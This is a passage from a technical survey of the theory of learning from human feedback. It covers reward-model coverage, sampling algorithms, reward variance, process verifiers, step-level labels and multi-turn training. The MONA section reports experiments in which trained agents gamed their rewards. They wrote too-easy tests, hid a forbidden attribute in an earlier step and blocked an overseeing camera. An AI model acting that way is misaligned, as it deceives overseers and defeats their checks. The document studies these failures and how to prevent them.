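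The algorithm measures the uncertainty about a pair of outputs by √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), as Zhu and colleagues do for pessimism. Here φ is the difference between the two outputs' features, and Σ is a matrix built from the pairs labelled in the first step below.

1. **Collect informative pairs.** For each prompt, the algorithm draws many pairs of outputs from the base model. It requests labels for the first pair whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold ν, then moves on to the next prompt. If no pair exceeds the threshold, it requests none.
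2. **Fit the reward.** Least squares finds the weights on the features that best predict the labelled differences in reward.
3. **Ignore uncertain scores.** For a new prompt, the algorithm draws a reference output from the base model and scores every other output by its predicted advantage over the reference. If the uncertainty of that advantage exceeds ν, the algorithm replaces the score with zero.
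4. **Sample by rejection.** It tilts the base model by these scores, using rejection sampling to draw one output. It then requests labels for that output and the reference, adds them to the data and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the algorithm picks one of the policies it has used at random and returns it.

The first step needs few labels because each labelled pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by at least 1 + ν². The features have limited length, so the determinant can grow only slowly with the number of pairs. The algorithm therefore soon runs out of pairs that exceed the threshold. In the earlier example with two features, after enough labels on outputs 1 and 2, the algorithm would not need to label outputs 4 and 3, which differ in the same way.

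Drawing more pairs per prompt improves coverage without using more labels. The chance that an output from the best policy is still too uncertain to score has two parts. One shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the other is roughly C divided by the number of pairs drawn per prompt, where C is the coverage coefficient. If C is 100, drawing 10,000 pairs per prompt reduces the second part to about 1%.

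The third step keeps the reward model's errors from dominating the search. Foster and colleagues set ν to β divided by a bound on the error in the fitted weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the error in any score that survives truncation to at most β. Tilting multiplies an output's weight by exp(error/β), so this error can change the weight by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. In the four-output example, however, the error on D multiplies its weight by 22,000 at β = 0.2.

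Truncation treats an uncertain output as exactly as good as the reference, whereas pessimism gives it a low score. Truncation therefore overrates the output if the reference is excellent. The guarantee relies on the first step having made uncertain outputs rare.

#### What it costs

To come within ε of the best KL-penalised true reward, SpannerSampling needs approximately

labels: (R²/β) · d² / min(ε, β)

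base samples: C · (R²/β²) · labels²

These formulas leave out constants and logarithms, including the dependence on the permitted chance of failure. With R = 1, β = 0.1, ε = 0.05, 10 features and C = 100, they give 20,000 labels and about four trillion base samples. Doubling C doubles the number of samples without changing the number of labels. For XPO, the label-efficient method with no known fast implementation, the corresponding label count is 40,000.

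Four trillion samples is too many for one fine-tuning run, so the theorem mainly establishes how the required number of samples grows. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors can be reduced. The number of labels needed also rises if each token position has its own weights. With 10 features at each of 100 positions, it goes from 20,000 to 200 million.

The extra sampling continues after training. The final policy is the base model plus a rejection step, so each reply takes up to about C base samples. A developer could train a model to imitate those replies, but that would be a separate learning problem with its own difficulties.

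#### Why the hardness theorem does not apply

The theorem from the previous section applies to proper learners, which request labels only for fresh samples from a policy in the class they are training. SpannerSampling is not a proper learner because it chooses which samples to label after seeing their features, and because its truncated policies fall outside the class.

In the Max-k-DNF construction, almost every base sample is a null response with no features. Two null responses have no difference in features, so SpannerSampling discards the pair without using a label. It keeps drawing until a clause response appears, which takes about exp(1/β) draws, and requests a label for that response. The labels provide information about the hidden solution, so the algorithm doesn't have to find it from the clauses alone, as a proper learner would have to.

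SpannerSampling still needs more computation when coverage is poor, as any method in this model must. It also needs a value for C in advance to set the number of rejection attempts. A developer could use exp(R/β) as a safe upper limit, but this would lead to many unnecessary draws. The algorithm is specific to linear features, and Foster and colleagues call extending it to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open.

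### Rewards that diffusion models can follow

Rejection sampling ignores similarities between outputs. An image is a point in d-dimensional space, and nearby points often have similar rewards, which an algorithm can exploit. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, work out which kinds of reward allow efficient sampling from a diffusion model's optimal policy. They assume exact access to the direction in which images become more probable at each level of noise, which the network estimates.

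#### With a KL penalty

Sampling is efficient when the reward is linear, because tilting the distribution by a linear reward only shifts the points at which the sampler queries the network. Moitra and colleagues extend this result to convex rewards that depend on only k directions in the space.

A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so the maximum of enough of these planes approximates it closely. The algorithm sums the exponentials of the planes, takes the logarithm, and shifts the result up slightly to get a function just above the reward everywhere. Tilting the base model by this function produces a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm samples from this mixture and uses rejection sampling to correct for the gap between this function and the reward.

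The method needs at most (1 + 4s)ᵏ planes, where k is the number of directions and s is the reward's steepest slope times the radius of the region, divided by β. With one direction and s = 5, that is 21 planes and an average of at most 57 attempts. Plain rejection sampling might need 22,000 attempts, because a reward this steep can vary by 10β across the region. Halving β raises the number of planes to 41 and the limit for plain rejection sampling to 485 million attempts. The advantage disappears as the number of directions grows. With 10 directions and s = 5, the bound is 17 trillion planes.

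High-reward sequences can be hard to find even when the reward is concave and depends on a single direction. Suppose the base model produces random lists of +1s and −1s, and the reward for a list x is −(a · x)², where a is a fixed list of whole numbers. A list with the maximum possible reward, zero, splits the numbers in a into two groups with equal sums. Finding such a split is NP-hard, and a sampler for a strongly tilted policy would find one whenever one exists.

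#### With a transport penalty

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the base model's outputs to turn them into the new policy's outputs. With its square as the penalty, weighted by λ, the best policy takes each base sample x and moves it to the point y that maximises

r(y) − λ · |x − y|²

If the reward is concave, finding a high-reward sequence is a standard convex optimisation problem. For other smooth rewards that depend on only a few directions, the algorithm can search those directions exhaustively.

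| Reward | KL penalty | Squared Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, few directions | efficient | efficient |
| Concave, few directions | can be hard | efficient |
| Convex, many directions | can be hard | can be hard |
| Concave, many directions | can be hard | efficient |

In the rows with few directions, "efficient" means polynomial in the size of the image but exponential in the number of directions. For convex rewards under the transport penalty, Moitra and colleagues prove hardness for a version of the problem with a fixed limit on the distance.

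The two penalties lead to different policies, so a developer can't choose between them on compute alone. In one example, a base model outputs single numbers, half clustered around −2 and half around 2, and the reward peaks at 2. The KL penalty keeps both clusters and reduces the share of the left one from 50% to about 11%. The transport penalty moves the left cluster to centre on 0, where the base model rarely produces anything.

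A transport penalty raises a safety concern because it allows a policy to produce outputs that the base model never would, so protections based on likelihood ratios no longer apply. Moving an image a short distance to raise a neural network's score is also a standard way to construct an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool the network. If the reward were concave, the search would be easy, but the reward could still be incorrect.

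Learned rewards are generally neither convex nor concave, and they may depend on more than a few directions. Moitra and colleagues also describe the effect of errors in the diffusion model's estimates as largely open. Their results are most relevant to rewards with a simple known form, such as a penalty for departing from a measurement.

### A tractable form of worst-case planning

Pessimism requires planning against the worst plausible case, which is NP-hard in several of the robust bandits from the previous section. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for the tractable case, with Euclidean balls and linear rewards and constraints.

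Their learner keeps a record of the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen. It gives each action the score

min over outcomes y: r(x, y) + λ · (unfamiliarity of x and y together)

An action with no familiar outcome gets a high score, so the learner tries it. It plays the top-scoring action repeatedly until the average outcome departs far enough from the record, then updates the record and chooses again. The number of updates grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. With λ near √T, the total regret is at most about

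q · (1 + (1 + 1/S)² · b² · d) · √T

d is the dimension of the outcomes, q is one more than the combined dimension of actions and outcomes, and b is the weight of the outcome in the reward after rescaling the balls to radius 1. S measures how far the linear equations stay from merely touching the edge of the outcome ball. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first obtained a rate of T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

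Choosing the action requires maximising a minimum, but convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum. This leaves a single quadratic problem with six quadratic constraints, regardless of dimension. An algorithm that Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still need many rounds to reach a low average loss. With 10 dimensions each for actions and outcomes, b = 1 and S = 0.5, the formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per round only after about 365 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also depends on smooth sets. Choosing among distinct token sequences is more like choosing among the corners of a cube, which is one of the NP-hard cases.

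### Rewards that give training something to follow

Most developers train by gradient steps, which don't require exact samples from a tilted policy, but each step depends on the reward model giving different scores to the policy's current outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these differences with the reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's outputs for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs.

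A short calculation shows the connection with training speed. Policy gradient methods move the parameters in the direction

E[(r − average r) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this vector is at most the square root of the reward variance times the typical size of ∇ log π. If the policy's outputs all score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero. The paper proves that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so training cannot quickly escape the flat region. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

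(reward variance)^(−1/3)

and this applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times longer.

Accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs. In the four-output example, the faulty reward model has a variance of 0.078 under the base model. Another reward model might score D, A, B and C at 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It ranks every output correctly, but its variance is only 0.00006, which makes the theorem's minimum training time about 11 times longer. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

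The paper's second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good output much higher than everything else and ranks nearly all pairs of the other outputs wrongly. Even with this model, the guaranteed training time is inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of producing the good output, so gradient training still needs coverage. The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for every output, trained with exact gradients.

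#### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory on language models, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy for six passes over its prompts, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They fitted five proxy reward models on different mixes of comparisons from the initial policy's outputs and from a public dataset of other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same scale, since multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without improving the reward model.

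| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
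| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset, and 0.94 with a measure combining variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence.

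A second set of experiments used four public reward models and several starting policies. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

A developer shouldn't choose a reward model for its variance alone, because variance counts mistaken differences in score as well as real ones. In the four-output example, nearly a third of the faulty model's variance comes from overrating D, and training would reinforce that error too. Collecting comparisons of the policy's own outputs seems to be a better approach. In the table, the reward models trained on more of these comparisons had both higher variance and higher accuracy on the text that training would use.

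### When judging is easier than producing

Training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it usually produces better models than DPO, which fits the policy directly to the same comparisons. It is not obvious why the reward model helps, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, and sampling new outputs from the policy adds no human judgements.

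In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first prove that DPO and optimising a policy against a learned reward model can be equivalent. DPO treats the policy's log likelihood ratios as a reward function. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions, and both methods fit the same comparisons, they find the same best fit. Optimising the policy against that reward then recovers DPO's policy, provided the optimisation is exact and the policy class contains the solution.

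Experiments did not match this prediction. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm for both routes. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct DPO's at every dataset size they tried. Another round starting from the DPO model also improved it, without new human data.

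#### A smaller set of policies to search

One explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge routes once it has learned that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall. To learn a policy directly, it needs enough data to choose the right direction in every square.

The same difference appears in the mathematics of token-by-token generation. Take the simple case with β = 1 and no preference among outputs in the base model. The optimal policy then chooses each token according to

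Q(text so far, next token) = log Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum covers every complete output y that begins with that text and token. A reward model only needs to score finished outputs. A policy has to take account of all possible continuations at every step, even if the reward is a simple function.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Swamy and colleagues therefore argue that the first stage finds a relatively simple reward, and the second searches only the policies that are optimal for such rewards. DPO must search the full set of policies with the same number of comparisons. With unlimited data, the two-stage method's advantage should disappear.

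Several results fit this account. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than same-sized models that expressed the reward through token probabilities, as DPO does. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as full-sized ones. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

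The researchers also tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than producing:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few steps, there is little planning to do. The second stage improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. The second stage gave no improvement.

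Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement of any kind. A reward model that never sees the reference text may predict ROUGE-L too poorly to guide training, even if the task is easy for someone who has the text. The main evidence comes from one summarisation dataset, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that this hypothesis held up better in their tests than the alternatives.

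Preferring simple rewards can also cause harm if the simplest rule that fits the comparisons is wrong, for example when a reward model learns that longer answers are better.

In this explanation, the advantage is needing less data, and it depends on the second stage finding good outputs. In the summarisation experiments, 25 samples per prompt were enough to find useful differences. But an output can be easy to judge and still infeasible to produce, such as a mathematical proof that takes minutes to check and years to discover. If the base model almost never produces a correct proof, even a simple and accurate reward model will give nearly every sample the same low score, and training will have almost no gradient to follow.

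## Judging and optimising one step at a time

A base model that gets each step of a long proof right half the time will almost never write the whole proof correctly. If the best policy gets every step right, the likelihood ratio between it and the base model is 2 at each correct step. Over 100 steps the ratio grows to 2^100, or about 10^30, and a search that samples complete proofs needs about that many samples. A search that could accurately check each step as soon as the model wrote it would need about two attempts per step, or 200 in total.

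### Coverage and value at each step

Foster and colleagues describe this easier search with a step-level coverage coefficient:

C_step = max π*ᵦ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The maximum is taken over every prompt, every prefix (the part of an output written so far) and every next step. A step can be a token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof. In the example, C_step is 2, while the coverage coefficient for whole outputs is 2^100. Given the earlier limit of exp(R/β), whole-output coverage can be that large only when β is small, at most 1/69 of the reward range R.

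To recognise a good step, the search has to know how well a partial output is likely to turn out. When the reward comes at the end, the KL-regularised value function gives the answer:

Q(x, y₁ … yₜ) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

The average is over the base model's completions of the prefix. The tilted policy chooses each next step with probability proportional to π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · exp(Q/β), so anyone who knew Q could sample from the policy exactly, one step at a time.

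Suppose the model writes each of the four outputs from the earlier example in two steps, first choosing either the pair A and B or the pair C and D, then choosing one output from that pair. With the true rewards and β = 0.2, the value Q is 0.37 for A and B and 0.79 for C and D. The base model chooses C and D 20% of the time, and weighting by exp(Q/β) raises this to 67%. The second step then chooses C over D 99.9% of the time. The model therefore produces C about 67% of the time, the same as when tilting whole outputs by the true reward.

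The difficulty is finding Q, because the average covers every possible completion. Any practical method has to estimate it from samples.

### Fitting the last step first

Foster and colleagues extend SpannerSampling to learn these values from a limited number of labels. Their multi-turn algorithm depends on resets, in which the model returns to an earlier prefix and writes a different continuation. Resets are easy for text, since a developer can feed any prefix back into the model, but often impossible for an agent whose actions have already changed the world.

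The algorithm stores a set of informative prefixes for every position in the output and repeats these steps:

1. **Start at the last position and work backwards.** For each stored prefix and next step, the algorithm generates two completions. One begins with the stored step and the other with a fixed reference step. The policies it has already fitted for later positions write the rest.
2. **Fit the values.** It subtracts the KL penalty from each completion's reward. The difference between the two results estimates how much better the stored step is than the reference. As in SpannerSampling, least squares then fits weights on the features to these differences.
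3. **Look for unfamiliar steps.** It runs the new policy forward from the stored prefixes, finds the step whose features the stored data cover worst, and adds it to the set.

The process ends when every step is familiar enough. The algorithm works backwards through the steps because the value of an early step depends on how well the policy will choose the later ones. Errors in the later values could grow along the way, but Foster and colleagues prove that the KL penalty keeps this growth small.

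The number of labels is polynomial in the number of features, the length of the output, 1/β and 1/ε. The computation is polynomial in those quantities and C_step, so it no longer grows exponentially with length. With 10 features, 100 steps, C_step = 2 and ε = 0.01, the settings in the proof still require more than 10^16 candidates at every step. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept.

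#### When step-by-step policies cannot represent the answer

The guarantee assumes that, at every position, the optimal policy tilts the base model by a weighted sum of that position's features. This assumption can fail even when the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

In the counterexample, each output is two tokens, each token is 1 or 2, and the base model chooses at random. Every output earns a reward of 5.7, and the output "2, 1" earns another 5.7. With β = 1, the tilted policy produces "2, 1" about 99% of the time. The first token earns the same reward whether it is 1 or 2, so the example gives both choices the same features. A step-by-step policy that uses those features has to choose the first token at random, so it can't produce "2, 1" more than half the time.

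The reward is simple here, but the value of the first token depends on what it makes possible later, which the features do not include. Swamy and colleagues used a similar contrast to explain why a reward model can be easier to learn than a policy. SpannerSampling for whole outputs still works on this example because it does not need a step-by-step policy. However, the computation it needs depends on coverage of whole outputs.

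### How a verifier's small errors add up

Developers often train a process verifier, a model that scores a partial output by how good its completions are expected to be. They let the base model complete many partial outputs, score the results, and fit the verifier to the average score for each partial output. The simplest way to use the verifier is to choose each next step with probability proportional to its base probability times the verifier's score. If the score were exactly exp(Q/β), this would sample from the tilted policy.

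*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in a verifier's scores can add up to a large one over a long output. In one example, the base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The ideal policy uses *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. The difference is negligible over 10 letters, but a typical string of 10,000 letters has about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, and the ideal policy would almost never produce that many.

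Another example uses a verifier that is accurate but one step late. The output is a string of 0s and 1s, and each 1 adds to the reward. The ideal policy writes 1 about 73% of the time. The late verifier gives the same score to both choices for the next digit, so the sampler follows the base model and writes 1 only half the time.

Errors do not build up in this way if the verifier's scores are consistent, meaning they are the exact values for some slightly different reward. Scores computed from a language model's own probabilities have this property. Scores from a verifier fitted by regression usually don't, because its training doesn't force the score for a prefix to match the average of the scores for the possible next steps.

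### Backtracking

The late verifier still provides useful information, since it shows whether the previous digit was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm called VGB, which can delete steps as well as add them. It treats all partial outputs as points on a tree, with the empty output at the root and complete outputs at the tips, and wanders around the tree at random. From a given prefix, it assigns these weights to its possible moves:

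- **Delete the last step:** the verifier's score for the current prefix.
- **Add a particular next step:** the base probability of that step times the verifier's score for the longer prefix.

Half the time, VGB stays where it is. Otherwise, it chooses a move with probability proportional to these weights. In the example with the late verifier, when VGB leaves a prefix in the middle of the string, it deletes the last digit 65% of the time if that digit is 0 and 41% if it is 1. Over many moves, 1s are therefore kept more often.

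Mistakes about partial outputs do not bias the final result. Define the weight of a branch in the tree as the base probability of its longer prefix times the verifier's score for that prefix. Under the rules above, the walk chooses among the neighbouring branches, in either direction, in proportion to their weights. In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. Only one branch meets a complete output y, and its weight is π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) if the score for finished outputs is exact. The walk therefore visits complete outputs in proportion to their probability under the tilted policy, whatever the verifier's scores for partial outputs.

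Inaccurate scores for partial outputs can still make the walk slow. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every such score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, the walk needs about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ moves for an output of H steps. It then has at least a 1 in 8(1 + ε)H chance of being at a complete output, and otherwise it starts again. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an output of 100 steps with scores that may be wrong by a factor of two takes 160,000 moves per run and at most 1,600 runs on average, or about 256 million moves in total. That is a lot of computation, but far below 10^30.

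#### Which errors the guarantee allows

Learned verifiers are unlikely to be accurate on every prefix. A second theorem requires accuracy only on average over the prefixes that the tilted policy would write, but it requires limits on both overrating and underrating. Its guarantee is also weaker. Most outputs of the tilted policy can appear less often than they should, but only by a bounded factor, so a developer can draw many outputs and keep the best. For 100 steps, a 10% average error and a 10% allowance for missed outputs, that factor is at most about 58,000.

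Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can turn a process verifier's accuracy on only the base model's own prefixes into a useful guarantee. Process verifiers trained on the base model's outputs therefore have the same weakness as reward models.

#### What the experiments found

With a trained verifier, when the task was to avoid the letter c, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than sampling without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. In a more realistic task, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. Both methods produced only valid tests, but VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better. Its error was 70, against 92 for sampling without backtracking. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests.

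When the letter e was banned, VGB also produced more coherent sentences, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. It usually needed more computation than sampling without backtracking. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at the first complete output. This can bias the result, and it means the experiments do not test the exact procedure in the theorem.

Backtracking corrects errors in judging partial outputs, but not errors in the final reward. If the learned reward overrates D, as in the four-output example, an ideal walk returns D as often as the tilted policy does. A good process verifier can even increase the danger by making it easy to find exploits that whole-output sampling would almost never reach.

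### Labels on whole outputs and labels on steps

People can also label each step, which shows where an output went wrong but costs more than giving the whole output one label. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends partly on how much information a single overall label contains.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner that has a fixed set of outputs, each with only a total reward. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the step rewards in each output add up to its total. This could go wrong if the fitted reward were too high for one step and too low for another by the same amount. The errors would cancel in outputs that contain both steps, but a new policy might use only the overrated one.

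They prove that such errors are limited when different routes pass through the same state. If the error on the way to a state varied from route to route, the totals for outputs passing through that state would vary too, and the fit would be poor. The error in the estimated total reward of a new policy is at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(M/δ) / N)

where N is the number of labelled outputs, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C_sa is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the data policy reach a given state and take a given action there. Consider a robot that crosses 100 rooms, each with two doors to the next room. If the data come from random choices and the new policy always goes left, C_sa is 2, although the ratio for the complete route is 2^100. Learning from total rewards is then no harder than learning from step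 rewards, apart from factors that are polynomial in H.

Text generated token by token does not benefit in the same way, because the state is everything written so far and two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that C_sa then becomes essentially the ratio for the whole output. C_step stays small because it compares only the choice at each step, not the chance of reaching that step.

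#### Learners that gather their own data

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that tries out policies and sees only the total reward of each attempt. The cost depends on coverability, which is the smallest value of C_sa that any one data distribution could achieve against every policy in the class. The learner needs about

C_cov · d · H³ / ε²

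attempts, where C_cov is the coverability and d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is only about H times as many as a standard method needs when it sees a reward at every step.

Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that chooses a reward function and a value function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict a high reward. They show that fitting the reward first and then exploring with it can fail however many attempts the learner makes, because the fitted reward can lead the learner to places where it never collects the data that would correct the error. RLHF usually fits the reward model first, so it could fail in the same way, although the failure comes from a worst-case example.

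Learning from overall labels can also take exponentially more attempts than learning from step labels. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems with d-dimensional rewards in which a learner that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d.

A simplified example shows how the total reward can hide information that the first step's reward reveals. A learner picks a direction in 100-dimensional space, and z measures how well it lines up with a secret direction, from −1 to 1. The first step's reward is (1 + z)/4. The second step's reward is (1 − z)/4, but never less than 1/8. Up to z = 0.5 the changes cancel, so the total is always 0.5. The total exceeds 0.5 only for better-aligned directions, which make up about one in 20 million. A learner who sees only the total therefore learns almost nothing from most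 attempts, while one who sees the exact first reward can work out the secret direction after about 100 attempts.

This does not contradict the positive result, because no single data distribution covers all those directions well, so the coverability is very large. It means a simple reward function is not enough to make overall labels efficient.

#### Turning overall labels into step rewards

Developers can also estimate step rewards without asking people to label steps, by having a policy μ complete a given prefix many times and averaging the final scores. Jia and colleagues prove that the right quantity to reward is the advantage, which is how much a step raises μ's expected final score. Rewarding the expected score itself can lead to the wrong policy.

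Suppose going left guarantees a final score of 0.6, while going right leads to another choice, between a score of 1 and a score of 0. The policy μ goes left, but would choose the 0 after going right. Rewarding each step with the expected final score under μ gives the left route 0.6 at each of two steps, for a total of 1.2. The best route gets 0 for going right and then 1, for a total of 1, so training prefers the worse route. With advantages as rewards, the left route gets 0, while the best route gets −0.6 and then +1, for a total of 0.4, which is the difference between the two routes' final scores.

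### Two continuations of the same conversation

The same idea applies to chatbots, with each reply as a step. Many developers train the chatbot only on the last reply and treat the earlier conversation as a fixed prompt. The chatbot then learns to continue conversations that another model wrote, and may do badly in conversations containing its own earlier replies.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proposes REFUEL, a method that trains a chatbot's replies at every turn using its own conversations. The current version of the chatbot talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two replies, y and y′, and continues the conversation separately from each. A reward model then scores both complete conversations. Because they share the same beginning s, the difference in their scores is an unbiased estimate of how much more y is worth than y′.

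The new policy is fitted by least squares so that

(1/η) · [log(π_new(y | s)/π_old(y | s)) − log(π_new(y′ | s)/π_old(y′ | s))]

matches that difference, where η controls how far the policy moves in one round. As in DPO, the normalising constant cancels between the two replies, so the method does not need a separate model of the values.

In the main experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reply. GPT-4 compared 500 of the trained model's conversations with those of the untrained model. The first three rows of the table show results for REBEL, a similar regression method for single replies, with different choices of conversation and turn.

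| Training method | Win rate after turn 1 | Win rate after turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL: last reply, existing conversations | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL: last reply, own conversations | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL: every reply, existing conversations | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL: every reply, own conversations | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 70B, without this training | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

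REFUEL did best of the trained models on average, and it beat the much larger Llama model at turns 4 and 5. A win rate measured on 500 conversations has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the individual differences are uncertain. The clearest pattern is that training the last reply on existing conversations helped in early turns but not in later ones.

In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets. On one dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while REBEL, trained on the last reply in existing conversations, won 70.4%. REBEL had the higher learned reward, 0.93 against 0.87, so choosing between the two by learned reward would have selected the one with the lower win rate.

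REFUEL's theoretical guarantee compares it with any policy that its training conversations cover. Coverage depends partly on the ratio between how often the two policies reach the same conversation history, and this ratio can still grow exponentially with the number of turns.

REFUEL gives an early reply credit for everything that follows, so a chatbot can learn to ask a clarifying question whose benefit comes later. This could also teach the chatbot to steer users towards topics where the reward model's scores are too high.

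### Rewarding each step only for approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step if a high reward follows later. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that removes this credit, called MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"). MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that step. The overseer predicts the step's long-term consequences instead of waiting to see the final score. An agent therefore gains nothing in training from setting up a later exploit, unless the overseer approves of the set-up itself.

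Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments where an exploit took more than one step:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests on their own merits, and this exploit did not develop.
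- **Reviewing loans.** The reward favoured decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, which the model was not supposed to use. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide this information in an earlier step for use in its later decision. With MONA it did not.
- **Moving boxes.** An agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

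These results support the proposed mechanism, but the researchers designed the environments to contain multi-step exploits, and the overseers could judge each step fairly easily. MONA does not prevent an agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. Its protection also weakens if developers base approval on how a step turned out, because later rewards can then influence earlier steps.

With MONA, the agent cannot learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer sees the value of its early steps. In the example with left and right, suppose the overseer approves of steps according to their advantage under μ. Ordinary training on the sum of the advantages teaches the agent to go right, because the 1 it gains afterwards outweighs the initial −0.6. MONA trains the first step on its own advantage alone, so the agent goes left and gets a final score of 0.6 instead of 1. This prevents an exploit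 if going right means blocking a camera, but it loses a real improvement if going right means trying a correct, unfamiliar way to prove a theorem.

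## When human ratings reward the wrong outputs

The methods for correcting a reward model with more or better-chosen labels assume that people's choices favour the better output on average. If raters share a mistake, training will still favour the wrong outputs even if the reward model predicts their ratings perfectly.

### Why more labels fix noise but not bias

Suppose output A is better than output B, and each rater independently picks A with probability 60%. One label is right 60% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose B looks better than it is, so each rater picks A with probability only 40%. Using the majority of 101 labels instead of one label then raises the chance of a mistake from 60% to about 98%.

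A Bradley–Terry reward model behaves the same way. With unlimited labels, it scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in the first case and lower by the same amount in the second. Random slips shrink the gap between the two scores but do not reverse it.

If raters in the four-output example actually rated D at 2, some of the earlier remedies would fail. Pessimism worked there because the data left D's reward uncertain. More labels from these raters would narrow the range of plausible rewards for D to around 2 and remove that protection. Retraining on the policy's own outputs would show raters more copies of D, and they would approve those too. A cap on the likelihood ratio would still work, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of D.

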